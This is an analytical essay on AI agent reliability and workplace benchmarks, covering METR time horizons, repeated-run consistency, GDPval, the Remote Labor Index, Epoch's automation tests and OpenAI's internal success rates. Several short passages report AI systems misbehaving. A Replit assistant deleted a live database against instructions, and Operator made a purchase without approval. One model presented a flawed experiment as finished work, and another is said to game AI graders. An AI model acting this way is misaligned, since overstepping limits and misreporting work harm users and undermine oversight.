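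He may have given it up too soon. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate on each of two kinds of task, with a half-life of one hour on hard tasks and ten hours on easy ones, and that tasks of every length are split equally between the two. The agent would succeed on 72% of one-hour tasks, 37% of five-hour tasks and 34% of six-hour tasks. It would fail in the first hour on 28% of its attempts, but in the sixth hour on only 9% of those still going, because nearly all the attempts that last that long are on easy tasks. A Weibull curve fitted to these results would show a falling failure rate, even though the rate is constant on every task. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao proved that the kind of curve METR uses can never rule it out.

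Zhao uses repeated runs to avoid this problem. With a constant failure rate, passing a one-hour task twice is exactly as hard as passing a two-hour task once, even if tasks differ in difficulty. In METR's data, for a typical leading model, two successes in a row were only as hard as one success on a task 1.3 to 1.4 times as long. Passing a two-hour task once was therefore harder than passing a one-hour task twice, the opposite of what a falling failure rate would produce.

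This could mean that errors compound, or that difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time a person needs. The result is also weaker in METR's newer data. When Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, it did not clearly hold for any of the ten leading models. The paper is a preprint, and AI assistants did much of its mathematics, though Zhao reports checking the proofs. The paper gives good reason to doubt that failure rates fall as a task goes on, but much weaker reason to think they rise.

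### METR's 80% horizons

The gap between METR's 50% and 80% horizons seems to have widened. The last row comes from the newer suite after the March 2026 correction, so only the first two rows are directly comparable.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | a little over 1 hour | about 10 |

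From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon grew almost fivefold, while the 80% horizon less than doubled. The Decoder noted that Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes was about the same as for older models. With a 50% horizon ten times its 80% horizon, Opus 4.6 would have a 99% horizon of roughly 20 seconds under METR's formula.

However, much of that gap comes from a few failures on easy tasks. METR refitted Opus 4.6's curve as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the only change was to count some failures as passes. The logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, so a few such failures flatten the fitted curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one.

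METR found that other reasonable curves could raise recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100% and lower their 50% horizons by up to 35%. Errors in the human times probably also make the 80% values too low, perhaps by around 20%. The penalty METR removed in March had generally lowered 80% horizons, so the 27-minute figure for Opus 4.5 is probably an underestimate.

When METR tested how well each method predicted results on task families it had left out, the best one gave every model the same steepness, which makes the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons identical for all models. So the data give little support to the idea that newer models are unusually unreliable for their ability. But the failures on easy tasks did happen, and they would worry someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised.

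### What repeated tries show

METR's repeated runs suggest that failures cluster heavily on particular tasks. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that 83% of METR's sets of runs on a task were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Zhao also cites Merlet Echavarría's finding that the task length at which a model has an even chance of succeeding four times out of four is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than its ordinary horizon. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard, an even chance of four successes would require an 84% chance of success on each try, and on the logistic curve above the tasks would have to be about seven times shorter. Agents are therefore a good deal more consistent on a given task than their average success rates suggest.

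Tau-bench, which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2024 together with pass^k, tests agents on customer service. The agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database, such as to issue a refund or cancel a booking. Cuadron and colleagues later found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. An agent that fails a task because the answer key is wrong will fail it on every try, so early scores on the original set understate how well agents did and can't be fairly compared with scores on the corrected set.

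Newer tests that require every attempt to succeed are still uncommon. IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was correct on all five attempts for 62.5% of AA-AnalystAgent questions. If every question were equally hard, this would require a 91% success rate on a single attempt. The model also succeeded in all 12 attempts at the Zero Energy hacking test, but that result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%.

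### The Princeton study

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from Princeton University, is the most thorough study of agent reliability. It tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It used the 26 sound airline tasks from tau-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark in which an assistant must browse the web, handle files and combine what it finds.

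The researchers ran every task five times under the same conditions. They also reworded the instructions in five ways, changed the format of the data, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. They used the results to calculate twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

Over those two years, the models' overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on tau-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents mostly coped well when tools failed, but many still did worse when someone rephrased a request, for example by saying "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways of doing a task. Recent models broke the rules of the customer-service tasks much less often. Their most common violation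 was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

This sounds worse than it is because of how the researchers score consistency. If *p* is the share of an agent's five runs that succeed, its score for the task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails. An agent that succeeds four times scores 0.36. A model that goes from never solving a task to solving it four times in five therefore loses most of its consistency score, although its chance of five successes in a row has risen from zero to about 33%. Rabanser and colleagues wanted measures that don't depend on ability, and this score meets that aim. But agents could have become more dependable at a given task even if their score stayed flat. The robustness measures are also limited, because many models already scored near the top and had little room to improve.

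The study also covers only two benchmarks and uses one harness for each. Its findings on rewording and confidence are more useful to someone choosing an agent than its overall score, because an ordinary success rate doesn't measure either.

### Has reliability kept up with ability?

Until March 2025, the 80% horizon on METR's tasks seems to have grown about as fast as the 50% horizon, doubling every 213 days compared with every 212. Ord's model explains why, since halving an agent's failure rate per minute doubles its horizon at every success rate. A lower failure rate also makes agents more reliable at tasks of a fixed length. On a one-hour task, an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would succeed 50% of the time, one with a four-hour horizon 84%, and one with a 12-hour horizon 94%.

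The evidence since then has been mixed. METR still describes the trends at 50% and 80% success as very similar and expects higher success rates to follow them, though nobody has a trend for 99%. Naam, however, points to much slower growth at 80% on real work inside OpenAI.

Even if every horizon grows at the same pace, those for higher success rates reach a given task length much later. Ord estimated that the 99% horizon would lag the 50% horizon by about four years, assuming a doubling time of seven months. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the lag would be a little under two years, or longer if one of the other curves is right. So reliability has probably improved about as fast as ability on tasks of a given length, at least up to the 80% level. People notice the improvement in reliability less because they keep giving agents longer and harder work.

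### When checking and retrying is enough

An unreliable agent can still be useful if someone can recognise a bad result and ask for another. With a 60% chance of success on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in three is 94%. This probability, called pass@k for k tries, only matters to a user who can tell which try succeeded. Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time, and a checker accepts every correct result and catches 90% of the wrong ones. If the agent tries again after every rejection, about 98% of the accepted results will be correct. If the checker catches only half of the wrong ones, the share drops to 89%.

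This works well in programming partly because automated tests are often good checkers. The agent's own confidence is a worse checker. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models were better calibrated, so when they reported being 80% sure, they were right closer to 80% of the time. But on GAIA, they were no better than earlier models at giving their right answers higher confidence than their wrong ones, and some of the newest models were worse. A user who kept only the confident answers would still accept many wrong ones.

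Clustering also limits how much retries can help. GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, so repeating identical attempts would not have raised its success rate much above two-thirds. For those tasks, a user needs a different model, a clearer request or a person to do the work.

Checking during a task helps more than checking at the end, provided each part has a checkable result. On Ord's model, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a job has a 93.3% chance of finishing each tenth of it. If a checker catches every mistake and the agent gets one independent retry per part, its chance of failing a part falls from 6.7% to 0.45%, and its chance of finishing the whole job rises to about 96%. In practice, checkers miss some mistakes and failures cluster, so the gain would be smaller.

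None of this works if the first failure does the damage. Rabanser and colleagues mention a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator, which bought something without the user's approval. In both cases, a check would have had to come before the action. They argue that coding assistants spread so widely despite their mistakes because people review the code before using it. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful when someone reviews its work, but a customer-service agent that issues refunds on its own would make the same mistakes with the company's money.

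## Tests of office, web and computer work

At work, people often want an assistant to fill in a form, correct a spreadsheet or draft a report. METR's tasks include little of this work, and tau-bench covers only customer service. Other tests cover it, but their scores differ widely. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3% on one test of professional work and about 64.5% on another.

### Browsers and desktops since GPT-4

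Researchers built the first widely used tests of this kind while GPT-4 was still the most capable model or close to it. The early agents in the table all ran on versions of GPT-4.

| Test | What the agent has to do | Best early agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (July 2023) | Carry out jobs on working copies of a shop, a forum and other websites | 14% | 78% |
| GAIA (November 2023) | Find a short factual answer by browsing the web and reading files | 15% | 92% |
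| OSWorld (April 2024) | Carry out jobs in ordinary desktop programs | 12% | 72% |

On GAIA, a program compares the agent's answer with the correct one. On WebArena and OSWorld, the agent has to change something, such as cancelling an order or reformatting a document, and a program then inspects the result. All three essentially count a task as done or not done.

The people compared with the agents on WebArena and OSWorld were computer science students rather than experienced office workers, and the OSWorld group had not used the programs before. A typical OSWorld task took these students about two minutes, yet the best agent failed about seven out of eight tasks. That looks worse than METR's estimate that GPT-4 succeeded half the time on tasks of around four minutes, probably because METR's agents mostly type commands and write code, while OSWorld's agents have to use windows and menus,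 which GPT-4 did badly.

Agents have since closed most of the gap. On Princeton's public leaderboard, the best agent had reached about 75% on GAIA by late 2025. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 scored 67.3% on a repaired version of WebArena and 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version of OSWorld. The OSWorld-Verified score is slightly above the 72% that the students scored on the original test. But the students may have failed some tasks because of faults that the repairs removed, so this is weak evidence that GPT-5.4 was better than them.

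OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra leaves out all three tests. For web research, OpenAI uses BrowseComp, in which the agent has to find hard-to-find facts. Astra scores 91.5%, Claude Opus 5 90.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol 90.4%, so this test hardly separates the leading models either. For computer use, the table lists OSWorld 2.0.

Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 includes partial credit for unfinished jobs, as do the scores OpenAI gives for Opus 5 (70.2%) and Sol (65.7%). OpenAI's table doesn't show the share of jobs completed in full. Astra can't have completed more than 72.6% of the jobs, because each completed job adds a full point to the total. It could have completed far fewer if many jobs ended nearly done.

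These results also cover only the tasks that work without internet access. Astra took about 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulation, compared with 75 for Sol. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives Fable 5.1 a score of 72.9%, which would put it 0.3 points ahead of Astra. OpenAI warns that the results in Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5.1 come from modified tasks and grading. The 72.9% probably comes from that documentation, in which case the lead doesn't show that Fable 5.1 is better.

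### GDPval: is the model's work as good as an expert's?

GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, compares a model's finished work with a professional's. The task writers came from 44 occupations and averaged 14 years' experience, according to *GDPval Benchmark Design*, and they based the tasks on their own work. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average.

Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes a few of the tasks used in these tests. In one, the model plays an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer preparing a quote for a possible client. It gets the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices, and must find the relevant World Health Organization standards on the web and return an Excel file. In another, the model turns two field investigators' reports and some images into a report on an insurance claim.

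A grader from the expert's occupation compares the expert's work with the model's, without knowing which is which, and either picks the better one or calls it a tie. OpenAI's main figure is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. When the test launched, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best with 47.6%, while OpenAI's own GPT-5 got 38.8%. The result is harder to dismiss as marketing because a rival beat OpenAI on a test OpenAI published. By March 2026, OpenAI reported 83.0% for GPT-5.4.

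The newest results are for GDPval v2, an internal test of longer projects in areas such as consulting, finance and design. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* puts GPT-6.2 Astra 6.2 points above GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders can't check this result. The gain also can't be added to the 83.0%, because the tasks are different.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. They think it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of the economy, as they say GDPval does. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that has its own benchmark, GDPx, and they prefer fields where the strongest models matter most, such as chip design and trading. They point out that many ordinary tasks already don't justify the price of a model like Fable 5.2. Their argument is reasonable for tracking the most capable models, but GDPval's broader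 choice of fields seems better for measuring how well assistants do ordinary office work.

### The Remote Labor Index: would a client accept it?

Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It consists of 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields, including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken the freelancer 11.5 hours, and the average was about 29 hours because some took much longer.

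The agent gets the client's brief and files. People then compare the agent's work with what the freelancer delivered, and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The best agent, Manus, passed on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). GPT-5 passed on four (1.7%).

The agents had so few successes that their order means little. From chance alone, Manus's true success rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 5%. Even 5% would be very low, and a flaw in the grading seems unlikely to have hidden a high rate.

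The 2.5% result is for the models of autumn 2025 and is a poor guide to what current models can do. GPT-5 scores 150 on the ECI. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GPT-6 Astra scored 169 in October 2026. That gap is as large as the one between GPT-5 and the best models of around early 2024. Some of the skills tested for the 2.5% result, such as making animations and 3D models, may have improved at a different pace from the programming and mathematics that weigh heavily in the ECI.

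### Agents' Last Exam: from a quarter to two-thirds?

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, built Agents' Last Exam from assignments that working professionals supplied. Yiyou Sun, one of the benchmark's main authors, says in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* that the group wanted to check predictions that agents would surpass people in almost all jobs between 2026 and 2027. In the first results, agents completed about one task in four. On the hardest tasks, their average success rate was 2.6%, according to The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’*. The models tested included GPT-5.5, then only months old.

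GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% in OpenAI's September table. If GPT-6.2 Astra's 5.2-point lead is over that score, GPT-6.2 Astra scores about 64.5%.

Agents' scores of 25% and, months later, 64.5% on professional assignments are not directly comparable. PYMNTS describes the early result as a share of tasks completed, while IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI's November comparison uses a partial-credit measure. A safer comparison stays within OpenAI's September table, where Claude Fable 5, released in June, has 48.7% and GPT-6 Astra has 59.3%. That is still fast progress, but a much smaller gain than the difference between the first two scores.

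OpenAI puts GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, but Astra's score covers 122 tasks and Fable's covers 113. The leaderboard left out nine tasks on which a fallback model had replaced Fable. If Fable scored about 59% on the 113, perfect scores on the other nine would have raised its result to about 62%, and zeros would have lowered it to about 55%. Astra would lead either way, by between about 2.5 and 10 points. With so few tasks, a lead near 2.5 points could easily be luck.

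OpenAI also emphasized that Astra's result cost about 5% as much per task as Fable's. However, it ran Fable at maximum effort and Astra one step below its maximum. thezvi found the cost chart the most comical in the announcement, because few users would have a reason to run Fable at maximum effort. Astra may well be much cheaper for this kind of work, but probably by less than a factor of 20.

### AutomationBench: are the records right?

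Zapier sells software that links business programs, so that, for example, a new order in one program updates a customer record in another. Its benchmark, AutomationBench, tests AI agents on this sort of work. Zapier's *Introducing AutomationBench* explains that after an agent finishes, a program checks the simulated business systems to see whether the agent updated the right records and sent the right messages. No person or language model judges the quality. Zapier keeps some of the tasks private.

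Scores rose quickly during 2026. In OpenAI's September table, the mid-year models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 scored 18.1% and 17.4%, while Fable 5.1 scored 31.4% and GPT-6 Astra 41.4%. In November, Hindustan Times reported 53.9% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 51.4% for Fable 5.2. It also listed GPT-6 Astra at 41.4%, as in September, which suggests the two sets of results are comparable. If so, the top score tripled in about half a year.

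This is the most convincing evidence of fast progress on office work, because a result that only looks plausible earns no marks. But the test covers a narrow kind of office work, since a program can easily check that a message went to the right customer but can do little to check whether the customer would find it helpful.

### Epoch's attempt to automate its own staff

Epoch AI came closer to real work by testing models on its own employees' tasks, starting with those of one researcher, Anson Ho. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, Ho describes giving some of his regular tasks to the best agents available in February 2026. They failed every one, though he expected this to change by the end of the decade.

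Epoch has since expanded the experiment into the Epoch Automation Reports. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported the first results in October in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They tested six leading models on 11 tasks from five areas of Epoch's work: designing graphics, writing short research reports, building interactive data tools, researching AI data centers, and designing research. Mantell and Stewart say that each model got about as much context as a new employee would, and its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task, without human help.

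Epoch marked the results against rubrics, which list what it would expect from an employee doing the same task. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, at 65%. Epoch would have rejected or revised every submission if an employee had handed it in.

The strongest models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. They were worse at choosing informative experiments and interpreting the results, a weakness similar to the one they showed on METR's judgement tasks. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, did poorly even on clearly defined tasks.

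In one of its failures, Astra produced a report that looked finished but was wrong. Its task was to run a small pilot experiment on other AI models. The experiment needed a token budget, which limits how much each model can write. Astra set the budget too low, so in 22% of the runs the model reached the limit while still reasoning and never gave an answer.

An experienced researcher would probably have noticed the blanks, looked at a few, raised the limit and run the experiment again. Astra treated the blanks as a key finding about the models' abilities. If a model is right in 80% of the runs it finishes, but 22% of its runs are blank and count as failures, its score falls to about 62%. The error would also most reduce the scores of the models that reason longest, which are often the strongest, so the experiment could rank the models in the wrong order.

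Such a report can still earn many points on a rubric. Astra did run the experiment, and a reader who saw only its write-up might not suspect a mistake. To find it, someone at Epoch had to know how these experiments usually go wrong, so using the model also takes the time of someone with that knowledge.

Fable 5.1 made a more visible mistake when it had to design a chart. It had plenty of examples of Epoch's style, but it crammed in so much information that the main point was hard to see. An Epoch designer given the same task made a simple, clean chart.

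In November, Epoch tested six models again, this time including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which by then were at the top of the ECI, Epoch's index of benchmarks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard for employees, so they still couldn't take over any of these tasks from Epoch's staff.

However, the test tends to produce that result because Epoch removes tasks once a model can do them. The test originally included making a basic chart, but Fable 5.1 could usually do this acceptably in one try, so Epoch dropped the task and now partly automates it in its daily work. If the task had stayed in with a score of 100%, the average would have been about 68% instead of 65%, and Epoch could have reported that AI could do one of the twelve tasks. The tasks Epoch removes are therefore at least as informative as the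 average score.

The test also has only eleven tasks with one attempt each, too few to separate two models a few points apart. Epoch's standards for a research report or a chart may be stricter than those of many offices. Hong and colleagues don't claim that AI is 65% of the way to doing the work, since the models may have met mostly the easier items on the rubrics.

### Why the same model can score 2% and 39%

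GPT-5 won or tied 38.8% of its comparisons on GDPval and passed 1.7% of the tasks on the Remote Labor Index in the same autumn. Both tests set professional tasks and have people compare the model's work with a professional's. The type of work explains part of the gap, since an assistant that writes a decent memo may be unable to make an animation. But the tests also differ in several ways that would affect the scores even if the work were the same.

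One difference between the tests is how much the model has to work out for itself. The account manager's task on GDPval comes with the client's request, the price list and the format of the answer. In many offices, working out what the client needs and finding the current price list would be a large part of the job. Epoch's graphic design task left much more open, because the model had to work out from examples what Epoch considers a good chart. Thezvi complains that GPT-6.2 Astra has trouble telling what the user wants, which would matter a lot on Epoch's task but hardly at all on the GDPval one.

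More context doesn't always make a task easier. AA-Briefcase, a test from Artificial Analysis, gives the model thousands of files from a project lasting several weeks, including emails, chat threads, meeting transcripts and large data exports. Much of the difficulty is in finding the few that matter. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that weaker models miss relevant files or produce unusable work. Stronger models meet the obvious requirements but miss details that emerge only when several sources are combined. An employee who had attended the meetings would already know many of those details.

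AA-Briefcase also shows how much partial credit can change the result. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rubric score, but it met every requirement on only 3% of the 91 tasks, or about three. A rubric average doesn't measure how many tasks a model completed. A model could score 65% by meeting 65% of the requirements on every task, completing none of them, or by meeting every requirement on 65% of the tasks and none on the rest.

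Requiring everything to be right also exaggerates small differences between models. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and a model has a 90% chance of meeting each, independently of the others. It will meet all 20 about 12% of the time. With a 93% chance, it will meet them all 23% of the time, so a gain of three points on the rubric nearly doubles the share of finished tasks. This may partly explain why GPT-6.2 Astra leads Fable 5.2 by only 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam but has more than twice its pass rate on the legal test Harvey LAB-AA, where a submission has to meet every requirement.

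The same effect helps to explain GPT-6.2 Astra's 19.3% on GDPx, because Kan and colleagues grade its legal and finance tasks as right or wrong by default. The 206 tasks are also meant to be very hard, and Claude Opus 5.5 led with only 12% when the test was released. Refusals lower the score further, since Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety systems sometimes block tasks in cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment. Kan and colleagues also publish a second ranking that leaves out those three fields and gives partial credit for law and finance. They think either ranking is defensible, which seems right, because a model that refuses a biologist's request is no help with that request, but the refusal isn't evidence of how well the model would do a company's accounts.

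GDPval's graders say which of two pieces of work they prefer, the model's or an expert's. They can prefer a model's report with a wrong figure that someone would have to fix before sending it, if the expert's version is worse, or prefer the expert's report when the model's was good enough to send. GPT-5.4's 83.0% could therefore be higher or lower than the share of its work that an employer could use unchanged. Epoch's graders had to decide whether the work met Epoch's standard, so a better layout couldn't make up for a wrong conclusion.

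The Remote Labor Index's 2.5% and Epoch's 65% measure different things, though a commenter below Hong and colleagues' article called the first a "starker counterpart" to the second. The 2.5% is the share of whole projects that a client would accept. The corresponding figure for Epoch's test is zero, because Epoch would not have accepted any of the submissions as they were. By that standard, the newer models did no better on Epoch's tasks than the older ones did on freelance projects, although Epoch had already removed the one task the newer models could do.

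Scores can also mislead when an automated grader judges quality instead of checking facts. Thezvi thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing work that AI graders rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. If he is right, its scores on tests with AI graders overstate how useful it is. AutomationBench avoids this problem because its grading program checks only the records and messages.

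The tests differ so much that the order of the models can change from one to the next. GPT-6 Astra beat Fable 5.1 by ten points on AutomationBench, tied with it on Epoch's tasks, and was a hundred rating points behind it on AA-Briefcase in Journal du Net's comparison. Gemini 4 Carbon beat Fable 5.2 on AutomationBench but scored 10.9% on GDPx, where Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%. A company choosing a model would learn more from trying them on a dozen of its own tasks, marked by the people who normally do that work, than from any of these rankings.

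## Whether higher test scores mean more finished work

To find out whether a company's staff finish more work with an assistant than without one, someone has to compare the same people working both ways. Even a test on the company's own tasks doesn't measure this. METR made such a comparison in early 2025, and the result surprised its researchers.

### METR's trials with programmers

METR studied sixteen experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. The developers described each task before starting it, and METR then decided at random whether they could use AI for it. Across 246 tasks, they took 19% longer when they could use AI. They nevertheless thought AI was speeding them up (Bowley, 2026, *METR’s developer productivity research*).

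The slowdown is now mostly of historical interest, because the assistants dated from the first half of 2025. Even then the effect may have been slight, since the interval around the estimate ran from 2% to 39%. The developers also knew their projects well. Kwa and colleagues found that maintainers finish changes to their own code many times faster than outsiders do, so an assistant can save them little time. The developers' mistake about their own speed matters more today, because much of the later evidence on productivity comes from asking people how much AI helps them.

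METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the original developers, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more, and by 4% for the new developers, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference. Bowley objects to posts that presented the 18% as a new finding about productivity, because METR regards the data as unreliable.

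The trial had problems mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably contributed.

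A made-up example shows how much this can distort the result. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI doesn't help with four of them and cuts the other four to two hours each, so the total falls from 80 hours to 48, a saving of 40%. If the developer withholds three of the four tasks that AI speeds up, METR gets data on only five, and the measured saving is 16% (from 50 hours to 42). METR thinks the problem affected a minority of developers and tasks, so the real distortion was probably smaller.

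Some developers were also less likely to finish a task if METR had barred them from using AI on it, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the slowest ones, the measured average time without AI was too short. Others worked on something unrelated while an agent was running, which made it hard for them to say how long either task had taken.

METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on how much AI helped. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) goes a little further, describing the new data as a sign that recent models speed developers up materially. That seems likely, because the estimate for the returning developers changed a lot and the main known biases make AI's benefit look smaller than it is. But the trial can't show whether the gain is modest or very large.

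METR may try shorter trials with better pay, or have each developer work entirely with AI or entirely without it. It could also give everyone the same fixed tasks, which would stop developers from holding work back. But they would no longer be doing their own jobs, and the trial would become more like a benchmark.

### Code that passes the tests but isn't good enough to use

Someone usually has to check an assistant's code before a project can use it, and most coding benchmarks leave that step out. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed SWE-bench Verified's automated checks. They covered three of the benchmark's 12 projects and weren't told whether a change came from a person or a model.

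Maintainers don't always agree with each other or with past decisions, so METR also showed them 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points lower than the automated ones. Without it, the gap was 35 points. Roughly half of the AI changes that passed the automated checks would not have gone into the project.

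Overly strict reviewing doesn't seem to explain the models' lower scores from maintainers. METR also tried accepting any change that the maintainer judged at least 80% of the way to acceptable, a standard that about 85% of the human changes met. The models' scores were still only about half their automated scores. Maintainers rejected some changes for poor style, which is often quick to fix, but they rejected others because they broke unrelated code or failed to fix the original fault.

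The comparison with people is somewhat unfair to the models, because they had one attempt, while human programmers can usually revise their work after a review. METR expects that better prompts and feedback would solve many of the problems, but each round of feedback takes up a maintainer's time, which is part of what an assistant is supposed to save. METR did make the review more lenient in one way, by telling the maintainers to overlook missing tests that they would normally ask for.

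It is much less clear whether the gap is growing. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated ones, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is almost no evidence of a trend. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and maintainers may well accept more of what current models write.

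### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published more recent figures for tasks that its researchers give to agents in their daily work. Its latest report came out on 18 November 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). In it, OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded in October on 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour ones, both at least double the March rates.

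The rates vary widely around the average, depending on the type of work. The table's figures come from OpenAI, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, and the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Communication and analysis are broad categories, while most other rows cover a single type of task.

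| Work handed to agents | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

These rates depend on estimates of how long a person would have needed and whether the agent succeeded. For an earlier version of the analysis, published in September, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the sessions. It grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would take, rather than timing people as METR does. It counted only tasks whose real outcome could be found, and left out uncertain ones. OpenAI has since updated its method, so some details may differ for the November figures.

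Leaving out uncertain outcomes can skew the success rate considerably. If 30 of 100 sessions clearly succeed, 30 clearly fail and 40 are uncertain, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Work with a clear outcome is probably also easier for an agent, because the agent can check its own progress. If so, the published rates overstate how often agents succeed at research as a whole.

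The September analysis also counted tasks as successes even when a researcher had stepped in. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. TechRadar describes the November figures as work completed without human intervention, so the two sets of results can't be read as one trend.

OpenAI warns that some of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. According to its September report, agents' work grew especially quickly between January and August in technical help and in monitoring training runs, two of the types of work they do best. If the same shift happened among the longer tasks, success rates would have risen somewhat even if the models had not improved.

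The shift toward easier tasks would have to be large to explain the whole rise, though. Suppose agents' success rates stayed at 60% on easy tasks and 15% on hard ones. For the average to rise from 23% to 46%, easy tasks would have to grow from 18% of the total to 69%. OpenAI also found that researchers were delegating more long and high-level tasks, which would push the success rate down. The models have very probably improved at this work, but nobody outside OpenAI can say by how much.

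OpenAI's researchers value the agents highly. In October, the median researcher's use of agents would have cost $2,400 a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. In one poll, 27 of 28 respondents preferred working with the newest internal model to working with both a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. In another survey, of 101 staff, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. When the question was instead about computing, the median answer was 30% of the team's supply.

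Answers to hypothetical questions are weak evidence, particularly since developers in the 2025 trial misjudged whether AI was saving them time. But agents can be worth using even at these success rates. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of the researchers were running at least four at once at busy times, so one failed task didn't have to hold up the rest. Failures that look like successes are a bigger problem, and some researchers complained of "AI slop" that needs close review before anyone builds on it.

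### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google

Google DeepMind published a similar chart of success rates when it released Gemini 4 Argon, though for only one period. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses both companies' data to estimate their agents' 80% horizons at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google.

Naam compares these with what one would expect from METR's tests. In METR's data, the 80% horizon doubles with about every five points on the ECI, so he can estimate a newer model's horizon from its ECI score. The estimates are about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long as its 16 minutes, and about six hours for Google, 41 times as long as its nine minutes.

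Some of the gap comes from this extrapolation. Naam's version of METR's chart ends with Claude Mythos Preview, at about four hours. That is 15 times OpenAI's figure and 27 times Google's. The newer models may well have longer horizons than Mythos, but METR hasn't confirmed the nine-hour and six-hour figures by measurement.

A more serious problem is that METR times newcomers to the code, while OpenAI's estimates may be for researchers who know it. If newcomers take 5 to 18 times as long, as contractors did compared with maintainers, sixteen minutes for an insider would be between 80 minutes and almost five hours for a newcomer, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to between twofold and sevenfold.

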